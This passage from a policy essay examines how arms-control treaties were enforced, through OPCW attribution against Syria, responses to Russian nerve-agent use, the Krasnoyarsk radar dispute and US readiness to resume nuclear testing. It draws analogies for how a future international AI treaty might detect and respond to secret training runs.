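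The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site in another member's territory at short notice to look for evidence of a violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) states that the accused state cannot refuse, and that the Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member has ever requested one. Governments probably fear that an inspection that finds nothing would clear the accused, as Lippitz and Strait warned, and that requesting one would lead to a request against them.

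### The threatened strike of 2013

On August 21, 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the 1925 Geneva Protocol barred it from using poison gas in war. President Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and he prepared to bomb Syria. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and the US Congress seemed likely to reject the strikes too.

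Russia and the United States then negotiated a deal. Syria joined the convention on September 14, 24 days after the attack, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships took out of the country in 2014 for destruction abroad. In return, Syria avoided the strike (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

UN inspectors had confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had fired it. The threat of force therefore achieved more than any later finding of guilt, even though Obama might not have been able to carry it out. But its success was incomplete, because Syria kept the weapons it had hidden. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the Syrian government declared 26 locations and that the OPCW believed there were another 100.

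The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on September 27 and said it would impose penalties if Syria broke it. But imposing them would take another vote, which Russia, Syria's main ally, could veto.

### How members got around the Russian veto

Syrian forces began dropping chlorine on rebel towns the next year. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether an attack had involved chemicals but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team of UN and OPCW investigators with the power to name culprits. In 2016 the team blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State for an attack with mustard agent.

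Britain, France and the United States then asked the Council for the sanctions it had promised in 2013. On February 28, 2017, nine members voted in favor and three against, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The Council was the only body that could impose a binding penalty, and it imposed none even though an official finding had named the violator.

On April 4, 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint team compared samples from there with chemicals from the stockpile that Syria had handed over in 2014 under its disarmament deal, and found that the sarin had probably come from the same source. On October 24, two days before the team was due to publish this finding, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the scene and had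 relied on poor evidence. It vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate on November 16 and 17, when the votes were 11 to 2 and 12 to 2, and the team closed.

No state has a veto in the OPCW, where most major decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. Britain proposed that the OPCW should name culprits itself, and on June 27, 2018, the Conference agreed by 82 votes to 24. Russia argued that only the Security Council had the right to name culprits. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019.

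The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN inquiries often use and which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. This let the team reach conclusions even though Syria refused to let it into the country, but it also made those conclusions easier for Russia to dispute. In its first report, on April 8, 2020, the team found that the Syrian air force had attacked the village of Latamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In later reports, it blamed Syria for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April. Two former OPCW inspectors had publicly doubted that there was a gas attack at Douma, but the team examined the theory that someone had staged it and found no evidence for this. By January 2026 the team had named those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*,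 and the Islamic State was responsible for one of them.

### What Syria paid, and when

The Executive Council responded to the Latamenah report in July 2020 by giving Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it had used and the places where it had made and stored them. Syria did not do so. On April 21, 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organization. This was the first time a member had lost its vote. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the decision passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed.

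On November 30, 2023, ten months after the Douma report, the Conference went further and called on members to stop sending Syria certain chemicals and equipment. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions. Support fell as the penalty came closer to asking members to act themselves.

The strikes were separate from the official findings. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, from which it believed the Khan Shaykhun attack had been launched. A year later it joined Britain and France in firing 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons program. The three governments acted on their own intelligence and without the Security Council's approval.

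| Attack | International finding against Syria | Response | Time from attack to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Ghouta, August 21, 2013 | None | Disarmament under threat of a strike, agreed September 14, 2013 | 24 days |
| Latamenah, March 24–30, 2017 | April 8, 2020 | Suspension of rights, April 21, 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 4, 2017 | October 26, 2017 | US missile strike, April 7, 2017 | 3 days |
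| Douma, April 7, 2018 | January 27, 2023 | US, British and French strikes, April 14, 2018 | 7 days |
| Douma, April 7, 2018 | January 27, 2023 | Call to restrict transfers, November 30, 2023 | 5 years 8 months |

The investigation took only ten of the 49 months between the Latamenah attacks and the suspension. The OPCW's members took 15 months to give it the power to name those responsible, and its team began work 12 months after that. Once the team had reported, the Council and the Conference took another year between them. If the team had already existed in March 2017, the total might have been under two years.

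### Whether naming Syria deterred it

Attribution does not appear to have deterred the Syrian government from using chemical weapons. The joint team first blamed Syria in August 2016, but attacks followed on Latamenah and Khan Shaykhun the next spring, and on Saraqib and Douma a year later. Syria had already seen Russia block sanctions by then, so it had little reason to expect a finding to lead to a penalty.

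Reports of chemical attacks did become much less frequent after Douma. The decline began a year before the Identification Team started work and two years before its first report, so the team's findings cannot explain it, though fear of future findings might have contributed.

Changes in Syria's use of chemical weapons match the dates of the military strikes more closely. Neither team has blamed Syria for a sarin attack that took place after the American strike of April 2017, but its forces continued to use chlorine, which is easier to obtain and harder to trace. That looks like partial deterrence, though Syria may also have been short of sarin. Reported use fell more sharply after the larger strikes of April 2018.

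The course of the war is another possible explanation. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the gas attack, so the Syrian government had what it wanted nearly a week before the missile strikes, which did not reverse that gain. With the suburbs of Damascus under its control, it had fewer besieged towns to attack. A ceasefire that Russia and Turkey arranged in March 2020 then froze most of the remaining front. The strikes, the victories and the ceasefire could each have made further chemical attacks less likely, and one country's history can't show how much each contributed.

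Chemical attacks may not have stopped. Mohammed Katoub, who represents Syria's new government at the OPCW, said the old government used chemical weapons for 12 years, most recently on December 5, 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*. That was three days before President Bashar al-Assad fell. Katoub's government has an interest in discrediting its predecessor, but if he is right, Assad's forces were still using chemical weapons more than three years after the suspension and a year after the call to restrict transfers.

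Supporters of attribution can reply that chemical weapons use might have spread further if nobody had named violators. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* made this case in October 2026, warning that unchallenged violations embolden others and pointing to growing allegations of chemical weapons use, including in Sudan. This is plausible but hard to test. The new allegations arose after the OPCW had begun naming culprits, so they count at least as much against the idea that naming is enough.

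### What changed after Assad fell

The suspension of rights mattered more to Syria's next government, which wanted international recognition and asked for its vote back. Inspectors have been in the country continuously since November 2025, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria added a production facility and two storage sites to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria's foreign minister said that by October the government had supplied 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

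The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on July 9, 2026, in a decision sponsored by 67 states. The suspension had lasted more than five years and was originally set to continue until Syria had completed everything the Council demanded in 2020. The Conference relaxed this condition in November 2025 through the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide in light of "any progress made" and included a statement that this set no precedent. Of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open.

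This flexibility was sensible, since the Council was rewarding a government that had not committed the violations and was helping to expose them. Here too, as Roberts would have expected, cooperation followed a change of regime. Losing the right to vote in The Hague gave the new rulers, who wanted acceptance abroad, a reason to cooperate, though it had done little to move Assad, who was fighting for survival with Russian protection.

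### Poisonings and gas attacks by a permanent member

Unlike Syria, a weak state that relied on another country's veto, Russia has its own. On March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison.

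Britain responded to the March 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury before any international finding. Eight days after the attack, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was highly likely to be responsible, and two days later she expelled 23 Russian diplomats. More than 20 friendly governments expelled well over 100 more. In April the OPCW confirmed which chemical had been used but did not identify the attackers. In August the United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons, first restricting exports of sensitive technology and, a year later, lending to the Russian state.

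In August 2020, less than two and a half years after Salisbury, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. The European Union and Britain took eight weeks to impose sanctions on six Russians and a research institute. The following year 45 governments used the convention's clarification procedure to question Moscow, which replied within the required ten days but gave no substantive answer. Britain now says it is highly likely that another poison, epibatidine, killed Navalny in prison in 2024.

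The measures after Salisbury clearly did not stop Russia from using nerve agents, but they may have discouraged it from doing so abroad. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, lists no later Russian nerve agent attack outside Russia. But a government faces fewer obstacles and less foreign anger when it poisons a critic at home, so Russia might have avoided attacks abroad even without the measures.

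In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, and tear gas against Ukrainian troops, and it imposed further sanctions. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of war. The OPCW called the evidence available at the time "insufficiently substantiated". It later confirmed a toxic substance in samples from the front in the Dnipropetrovsk region, again without saying who had used it. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, as TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports.

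In November 2026 Ukraine published its own 79-page report blaming Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW's staff said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met their standards. Thirty-five countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy claimed that it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Ukraine and Britain want the OPCW to name those responsible. The 2018 decision allows the OPCW to help a member identify who used chemical weapons on that member's territory, but by late November the OPCW had not issued a finding against Russia.

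Russia's penalty inside the organization has been small. In 2023 Russia won 65 votes for a seat on the Executive Council, one fewer than it needed, and lost its place for the first time. It received 56 votes in 2024, 51 in 2025 and 46 on November 24, 2026, when Poland won 117 and Estonia 111 (TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* gives most of these figures). The ballots are secret, so governments could vote against Russia with little fear of retaliation. Many were also reacting to the invasion of Ukraine. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* cites both the invasion and violations of the convention. Russia is still a member and can vote in the Conference, and Britain says Russian forces are still using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

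### An AI inspectorate that can name violators

Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Syrian case that enforcement can deadlock when an inspectorate depends on the Security Council for it. They ask which actions an AI body should be able to take on its own.

The 2018 vote suggests that a treaty could let a large majority of members authorize findings and penalties. That requires many members, since nobody could outvote the accused in an agreement between only the United States and China. Negotiators would also have to grant the power to name violators when they write the treaty, because a government will accept a neutral investigator more readily before it knows who will be investigated. Waiting would also cause delay. The OPCW spent months creating its team, which would be long enough to finish several training runs.

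A body of this kind would make it harder for other governments to claim that the facts were unclear, which could matter if the violator depended on their countries for chips or customers. It could call on members to stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to a state that conducted a secret training run, much as the OPCW called for a stop to certain exports to Syria. However, 45 OPCW members abstained from the Syria vote, even though most of them traded little with Syria. More would probably abstain if the target were one of the world's two largest economies.

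In the earlier illustrative figures, a 70 percent chance of attribution and a 50 percent chance of a response after it gave an overall chance of about 17 percent. If the violator's veto and economic weight cut the chance of a response to 20 percent, the overall chance would drop to about 7 percent. If a good inspectorate then raised the chance of attribution to 95 percent, the overall chance would recover only to about 9 percent. With the original 50 percent chance of a response, the same inspectorate would have raised the overall chance to 23 percent.

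Some designers of AI treaties have borrowed from the convention. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortens the convention's deadline for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five, because digital developments spread quickly. A shorter deadline is useful for resolving honest misunderstandings, but it would not have helped much in the Navalny case, because Russia answered on time and revealed nothing.

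Suspending a violator's rights might hurt more under an AI treaty than it hurt Syria. If members exchanged declarations of their large training runs, a suspended state would no longer receive its rivals' declarations. But it would presumably stop declaring its own runs in return, so if the treaty had only two members, suspension would in effect end it.

An inspectorate also needs money from the states it may have to accuse. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Its director-general announced a pause in operations for December that could include the deployments to Syria. The United States was not under investigation and had supported the work in Syria. An AI inspectorate that took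 most of its budget from the United States and China would be more vulnerable, because either could weaken it by paying late, without casting a veto or disputing a finding. Collecting several years' funding in advance would reduce that risk.

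## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the search for a proportionate response

Unlike Syria, which could deny dropping chlorine on its own towns, the Soviet Union could not deny that it was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was 30 stories high, and American satellites could photograph it. In 1984 President Reagan found that it violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and both houses of Congress later agreed. Four years after the finding, his advisers were still arguing about how to respond.

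### What the law allows an injured government to do

Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government may suspend or end a treaty if the other side has committed a material breach, which includes violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a summary of the law in July 1988 with the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. According to the official commentary cited in the summary, the breach must be serious, but it can involve a secondary provision if a party thought that provision essential to making the treaty work.

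A government can also keep the treaty in force and take a countermeasure, an act the treaty would normally forbid. In late 1988, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* relayed the Pentagon's account of the conditions. A countermeasure must be necessary to end, prevent or remedy the violation, and "not out of proportion to the violation and the injury suffered". The injured government must also conclude that negotiation offers no real promise. The countermeasure does not have to copy the violation, and the Pentagon thought the United States could go somewhat further than Moscow had, as long as the aim was to bring Moscow back into compliance.

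Finally, a government can do anything that it was free to do anyway, which needs no legal excuse.

| Response | What the law requires | Example from 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or end the treaty | A material breach | Leaving the ABM Treaty |
| Countermeasure | Necessity and proportion | Missile defenses at two sites, when the treaty allowed one |
| Act that the treaty never restricted | Nothing | More long-range missiles, or refusing to sign another treaty |

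The law of countermeasures is meant to restore compliance, so it suits a response with that aim better than one meant to punish. A government that wanted to punish, as Iklé recommended, would have to rely mainly on acts the treaty never restricted, such as most of the military buildup he had in mind.

### Why the treaty restricted where radars could stand

The ABM Treaty prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against missiles. A country with such a defense might think it could attack first and survive the other side's weakened reply. Interceptor missiles were quick to deploy. The Pentagon estimated that the first sites of one Soviet system could be ready about two months after construction began. But a nationwide defense also needed large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to track incoming warheads. These radars took years to build.

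The negotiators therefore restricted the radars so that each side would have years of warning if the other was preparing to break out of the treaty. Article VI(b), quoted in Nitze and Timbie's *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk met neither condition. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, including missile fields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

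American agencies disagreed about whether the radar could direct interceptors in a battle. CIA director William Webster thought it was probably there to fill a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. A legal site would have been in a northern wasteland where building was very difficult. If he was right, Moscow broke the treaty largely for convenience, and its gain was modest. Whatever Moscow's motive, the radar shortened the warning that the treaty was meant to provide.

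### The argument in the Situation Room

The treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by October 1988. On July 6 Reagan met his senior advisers to discuss whether to declare a material breach. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, he began by saying that everyone considered the radar a serious violation. He wanted to know what the United States would gain or risk by going further.

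Carlucci wanted to declare a breach at the review and then work out a response with Congress. He said the radar was "militarily at the heart of the Treaty", and that if Reagan did not act, no future president would. Attorney General Edwin Meese agreed. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to construction in October 1987, but Meese said a burglar who climbs back out of the window has still committed a crime. He thought Reagan could declare a breach and promise in the same statement to stay in the treaty. Twenty senators, including Malcolm Wallop, had also urged Reagan to declare a breach. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation, wanted to use the threat of a declaration as leverage.

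Secretary of State George Shultz was traveling in Asia, so his deputy, John Whitehead, argued against declaring a material breach. Whitehead thought pressure was already working. Moscow had stopped building the radar and had hinted that it might take it down as part of START, the strategic arms treaty the two countries were still negotiating. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, called "material breach" "magic words" that would signal an American plan to withdraw. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, expected the declaration to have no practical effect, because Moscow could use the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to delay for years.

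General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a radar that had never been switched on could not yet be a material breach. He also foresaw that the Soviet Union might dismantle it and then demand that the United States do the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The Soviet Union said those radars also broke the treaty, while the United States said they were permitted upgrades of older ones.

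The opponents also feared what would happen if the treaty ended. After hearing about the meeting, Shultz wrote in a message that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States "to exploit defenses in the near term". It had production lines and a network of new radars, whereas the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program for defending the United States against missiles, was still at the research stage. This was a clear case of self-deterrence. In the formula for the value of cheating, the penalty C would have been negative at first, because ending the treaty would have given the violator a further advantage.

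William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, was the only person at the meeting who openly objected to the treaty itself. He thought it held back the United States more than the Soviet Union, and that the prospect of unrestrained American research would scare Moscow into removing the radar. But his plan needed full funding, and he admitted Congress had not been supportive.

Powell said that nobody was proposing to suspend any part of the treaty and that "we are kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning military programs that the United States could start or expand in return. A declaration would therefore have asserted a right to retaliate without any plan for using it. James Miller, the budget director, then asked how likely a declaration was to make Moscow take the radar down, and the minutes record no answer.

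### Eleven options and no good one

Reagan did not declare a breach. In a second memorandum with the same title, Powell had warned him that it would be hard to explain why he was acting now, after Moscow had halted construction, and that no proportionate response was ready. In August Reagan signed the order reproduced in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312*. The delegation was to warn Moscow that the United States might declare a breach after the review, and that it would conclude no START treaty, and no agreement on missile defense and space weapons, while the radar stood. The Pentagon was to prepare possible responses by November 1, in enough detail that work on them could begin "without further study".

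The White House made part of this public in a statement on August 8 (Reagan Library, 1988). The review ended on August 31 without a settlement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States said that it had spent more than five years asking the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, and that it would now "have to consider" declaring a material breach.

The Pentagon came up with 11 options and judged them by 13 criteria, including cost, speed, reversibility and leverage over Moscow. None met all 13. The United States could deploy 50 more Minuteman missiles, keep old bombers and submarines in service, add decoys to its warheads or build a limited missile defense. It could also boycott a meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum for complaints. Carlucci thought all the options had limited military value and that Congress would probably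 not pay for the weapons. A large SDI test could not take place for two years. The planners also rejected delaying the retirement of two submarines, because both would run out of fuel during 1989.

The Pentagon's report also weakened an assumption behind the July argument. Powell's staff had told Reagan that he would have to declare a material breach before doing anything the treaty forbade, but the Pentagon concluded that a proportionate countermeasure required no such declaration. Carlucci, who had pressed for a declaration in July, now called the refusal to conclude START "a most fitting political response" and said any further steps should build on it.

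### What Moscow knew and what it offered

Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was justified. In a December 24, 1986 note, Vitaly Katayev (1986), who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because it faced inward. He also recorded that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

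Moscow then tried to get something in exchange for correcting the violation. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, sent the leadership a paper, now held by the National Security Archive as *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested extending the halt in construction if Washington stopped work at Fylingdales and agreed to discuss its radars. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have restricted SDI, which Moscow badly wanted to stop. If Washington had accepted, the Soviet Union would have gained a concession by breaking the treaty and then offering to stop.

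The Soviet offers changed quickly once the review began. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a series of lunches in Geneva between Burns and Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat. On August 24 Karpov said Moscow knew the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to limit it to tracking objects in space, and when Burns showed no interest, he said Moscow might have to destroy it. Six days later he had no authority to promise that, and said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He suggested that the two countries run the radar together instead.

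In September Shevardnadze proposed turning the site into an international center for space research. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Shultz was willing to consider this if the radar itself disappeared. At the next meeting, according to the State Department's record, Moscow offered to dismantle the transmitting antenna but keep the building. Nitze and his colleague James Timbie wanted both antennas and their buildings destroyed, so that rebuilding the radar would take years, restoring the warning time that the treaty's negotiators had intended in 1972.

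A year later, in September 1989, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reports. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said that Soviet leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth about it, and implied that the military had misled them. Katayev's note shows that at least one official in Moscow had understood almost three years earlier that the radar violated the treaty. Demolition began in May 1990.

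### Did refusing to sign START work?

These events can be read as a proven violation that went unpunished for years. The United States imposed no fines, suspended nothing and built no weapon in response. The Soviet Union lost what it had spent on the radar and had to pay to remove it, but it would have lost most of that money whenever it complied with an American demand. A comment piece in the Los Angeles Times (1989) called the mild reaction to Shevardnadze's admission astonishing. The treaty also failed to deter Moscow from starting construction. A future violator could conclude that, at worst, it would have to stop.

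The other reading is that refusing to conclude START was a response, and that it worked. Kampelman told the July meeting that it was "certainly a response", though perhaps not a sufficient one. It was also much easier to carry out than anything on the Pentagon's list, because Reagan only had to refuse to sign, which required no money from Congress and no help from allies. The threat was believable because even a president who wanted to drop the condition would have faced a Senate that had voted overwhelmingly to call the radar a violation, and 34 senators could block a treaty. In 1980 the Carter administration had weakened a similar warning over Sverdlovsk by saying how much it wanted the treaty at stake. In 1988 the Reagan administration set a firmer condition and told Moscow what it had to do to meet it.

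There is good evidence that the refusal mattered. Whitehead and Shultz reported Soviet hints about removing the radar as part of START. Shevardnadze told the parliament that dismantling it was "opening the way to the conclusion of the strategic arms agreement", and officials in both countries gave the same reason when demolition began.

But for most of this time Moscow was blocking START too. It insisted that Washington first promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that this legal link kept the talks deadlocked. He had been urging his government since 1986 to replace it with a political statement. Moscow dropped the demand at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*), the same month Gorbachev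 promised to dismantle the radar. Until then, Washington was withholding a treaty that Moscow was not yet ready to sign. The American refusal began to hurt Moscow only when it decided it wanted START on terms Washington might accept.

Gorbachev also had his own reasons to remove the radar. He wanted to hold the United States to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty, which would have kept most SDI testing in laboratories, and he could hardly do that while breaking the treaty himself. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Shevardnadze's admission removed one of the main American arguments for SDI, as he no doubt intended. Shevardnadze himself told the parliament that the government was "saving the ABM treaty". He and Gorbachev were also trying to show that Soviet foreign policy had changed. In the same address, Shevardnadze (1989, *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme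 Soviet*) condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. Earlier leaders had started both the radar and the war, so the mistakes were easier for him and Gorbachev to admit. The Soviet Union had new leaders, though not the change of regime that Roberts thought violators usually needed.

The same leaders were hiding a biological weapons program at the same time. Nine months after Shevardnadze admitted the radar violation, his talking points still included a denial that the Soviet Union had biological weapons. If Gorbachev's new foreign policy had been enough to end violations, it should have ended both. Washington had made START conditional on resolving the radar violation but seems to have attached no such condition to the biological weapons program. This supports the view that the condition helped, but there were other differences that could explain the outcome. The radar was visible to satellites,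 unfinished and not very valuable, while the biological weapons program was secret and the military thought it was important.

The U.S. refusal to conclude START probably influenced when and how completely Moscow gave in, while Gorbachev's aims made him willing to do so. The same pressure might have achieved little against a government that did not want START or did not care about the ABM Treaty. The United States also had time to wait, because the radar was three to four years from working and Moscow would not benefit from it in the meantime.

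### Preparing responses to an AI violation

No AI treaty has faced this problem, so Krasnoyarsk's lessons for AI are arguments by analogy. One concerns how to define a violation. The 1972 negotiators only partly defined the difference between permitted and forbidden radars. Hammer, in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, blamed this for the "cover story" that Moscow used at Krasnoyarsk. Even so, the rule about location was clear enough that a photograph could settle most of the argument. An AI treaty could make it a violation to operate any unregistered computing site above a certain size, whatever the chips were doing. In the invented case of the cold store, Washington would then have to prove only that the chips were there, not that they had carried out a forbidden training run. The treaty should also state that building such a site is itself a breach.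 Otherwise, officials could argue, as Herres did about the radar, that nothing serious had happened until someone switched the site on.

The parties would also need to prepare responses before they signed. Reagan ordered a list of options four years after finding a violation, and the Pentagon then discovered that the weapons needed new money, the tests were years away and two submarines would soon run out of fuel. An American administration could instead give Congress a list of responses when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and request the legal authority and funds to carry them out. It would have to update the list regularly, because chips and models become obsolete faster than submarines. The list should also include some measures it could take without ending the treaty. If China were better placed to expand training quickly, Washington would hesitate to end a training cap for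 the same reason Shultz hesitated over the ABM Treaty. Beijing would have the same problem if the United States were better placed.

The best response to Krasnoyarsk relied on a later agreement that the violator wanted. Negotiators could create the same incentive by dividing an AI treaty into stages. The first might require declarations of large training runs. The second might offer each country something more valuable, such as easier access to advanced chips for China and verified limits on Chinese military AI for the United States. A country that cheated in the first stage would not get the second. For now, the United States has little of this kind to offer, since it has said its chip controls are not negotiable.

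Refusing a future agreement is also easier than leaving an existing one. Before signing START in July 1991, Moscow declared that it could withdraw if the United States violated or ended the ABM Treaty. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START. Russia would have had to give up an agreement already in force, whereas Reagan had only needed to hold off on a future one.

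Waiting would be less effective against a secret training run. Dismantling the radar removed nearly all of Moscow's gain, but a country that gives up an illegal data center can still keep the model. If the violator keeps 60 of a gain of 100, refusing it an agreement worth 50 will not deter it, however certain the refusal. The agreement would have to be worth more to the violator than the model, and the injured country would have to be able to do without that agreement for longer. This could be difficult if both governments thought they urgently needed the next stage to make AI safer. The run in the cold store took about six weeks, so by the time a refusal began to harm the violator, it could be using the model to build a successor.

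## Resuming the forbidden activity as a response

When Reagan refused to sign START, he withheld something Moscow did not yet have. An injured government can also take back something it has already given, by restarting whatever the treaty made it stop. It can do this without other countries' votes, and nobody can veto the decision. But to be ready to restart, it has to keep the necessary people, plants and plans while the treaty is in force.

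Readiness limits the damage from cheating, because a violator has less time to exploit its advantage if the other side can catch up quickly. This lowers the kept gain, K, in the earlier formula. Readiness also makes the threat to end restraint believable. A government considering a secret nuclear test will not worry much about a rival that has sold its drilling rigs and lost its engineers. But even perfect readiness adds no penalty, so, as Iklé argued, it may not deter cheating by itself. Readiness works best against a violator that wants the treaty to survive, as in the repeated game.

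### How the United States returned to nuclear testing

The United States and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed with the first of 45 tests in 65 days, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by Ogle, a Los Alamos scientist who helped run American tests for decades. Kennedy complained that Moscow had prepared its tests "while we were at the table negotiating with them".

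The United States exploded a device under the Nevada desert two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but it did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. The weapons laboratories still had their test crews in Nevada, partly because planning nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors had kept the crews busy. Ogle's colleagues attributed this to luck rather than planning. In the Pacific, the military task force that ran the tests had dissolved. The Atomic Energy Commission had planned in 1960 to cut the contractor staff at its proving ground there from 450 to about 300, and the annual cost from $8.6 million to $5 million. The Pentagon had decided that being able to resume Pacific testing within 12 months was no longer worth the money.

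The Pacific tests then went badly. One Thor missile broke up a minute after launch and dropped debris on Johnston Island, the launch site. Another burned on the pad and contaminated it with plutonium. The high-altitude tests ended in November 1962, 14 months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Politics caused some of the delay. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* describes months of hesitation in Washington before the atmospheric tests. When Moscow announced that it would resume testing, the White House called the American stockpile "wholly adequate" in a statement archived by the American Presidency Project. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe later reported that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas.

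The American tests did not stop the Soviet ones, which continued through 1962. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to ban all but underground tests. Renewed testing may have helped bring about the treaty by increasing public fear of fallout, but the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments by then.

### The safeguard that decayed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: an active program of underground tests, strong laboratories, better monitoring of other countries, and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly, which officials called Safeguard C.

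At first the United States took its readiness to resume atmospheric testing seriously. By 1965 it could test within two months of an order. The Air Force kept bombers ready to drop test devices, and three jets served as flying laboratories. *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, an exhibit by Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, describes full-scale exercises in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people. Between exercises, the crews kept in practice by studying solar eclipses and the northern lights.

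In October 1969 the government cut the program to save money. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) records that contractor support then fell by about half, the joint exercises stopped, and the commission disposed of its construction equipment on Johnston Island and in Hawaii. Planners now expected to need five or six months for the simpler tests and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude ones. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support, President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from Safeguard C, and the program ended. Two years later the Joint Chiefs still reported that support for the safeguard was adequate.

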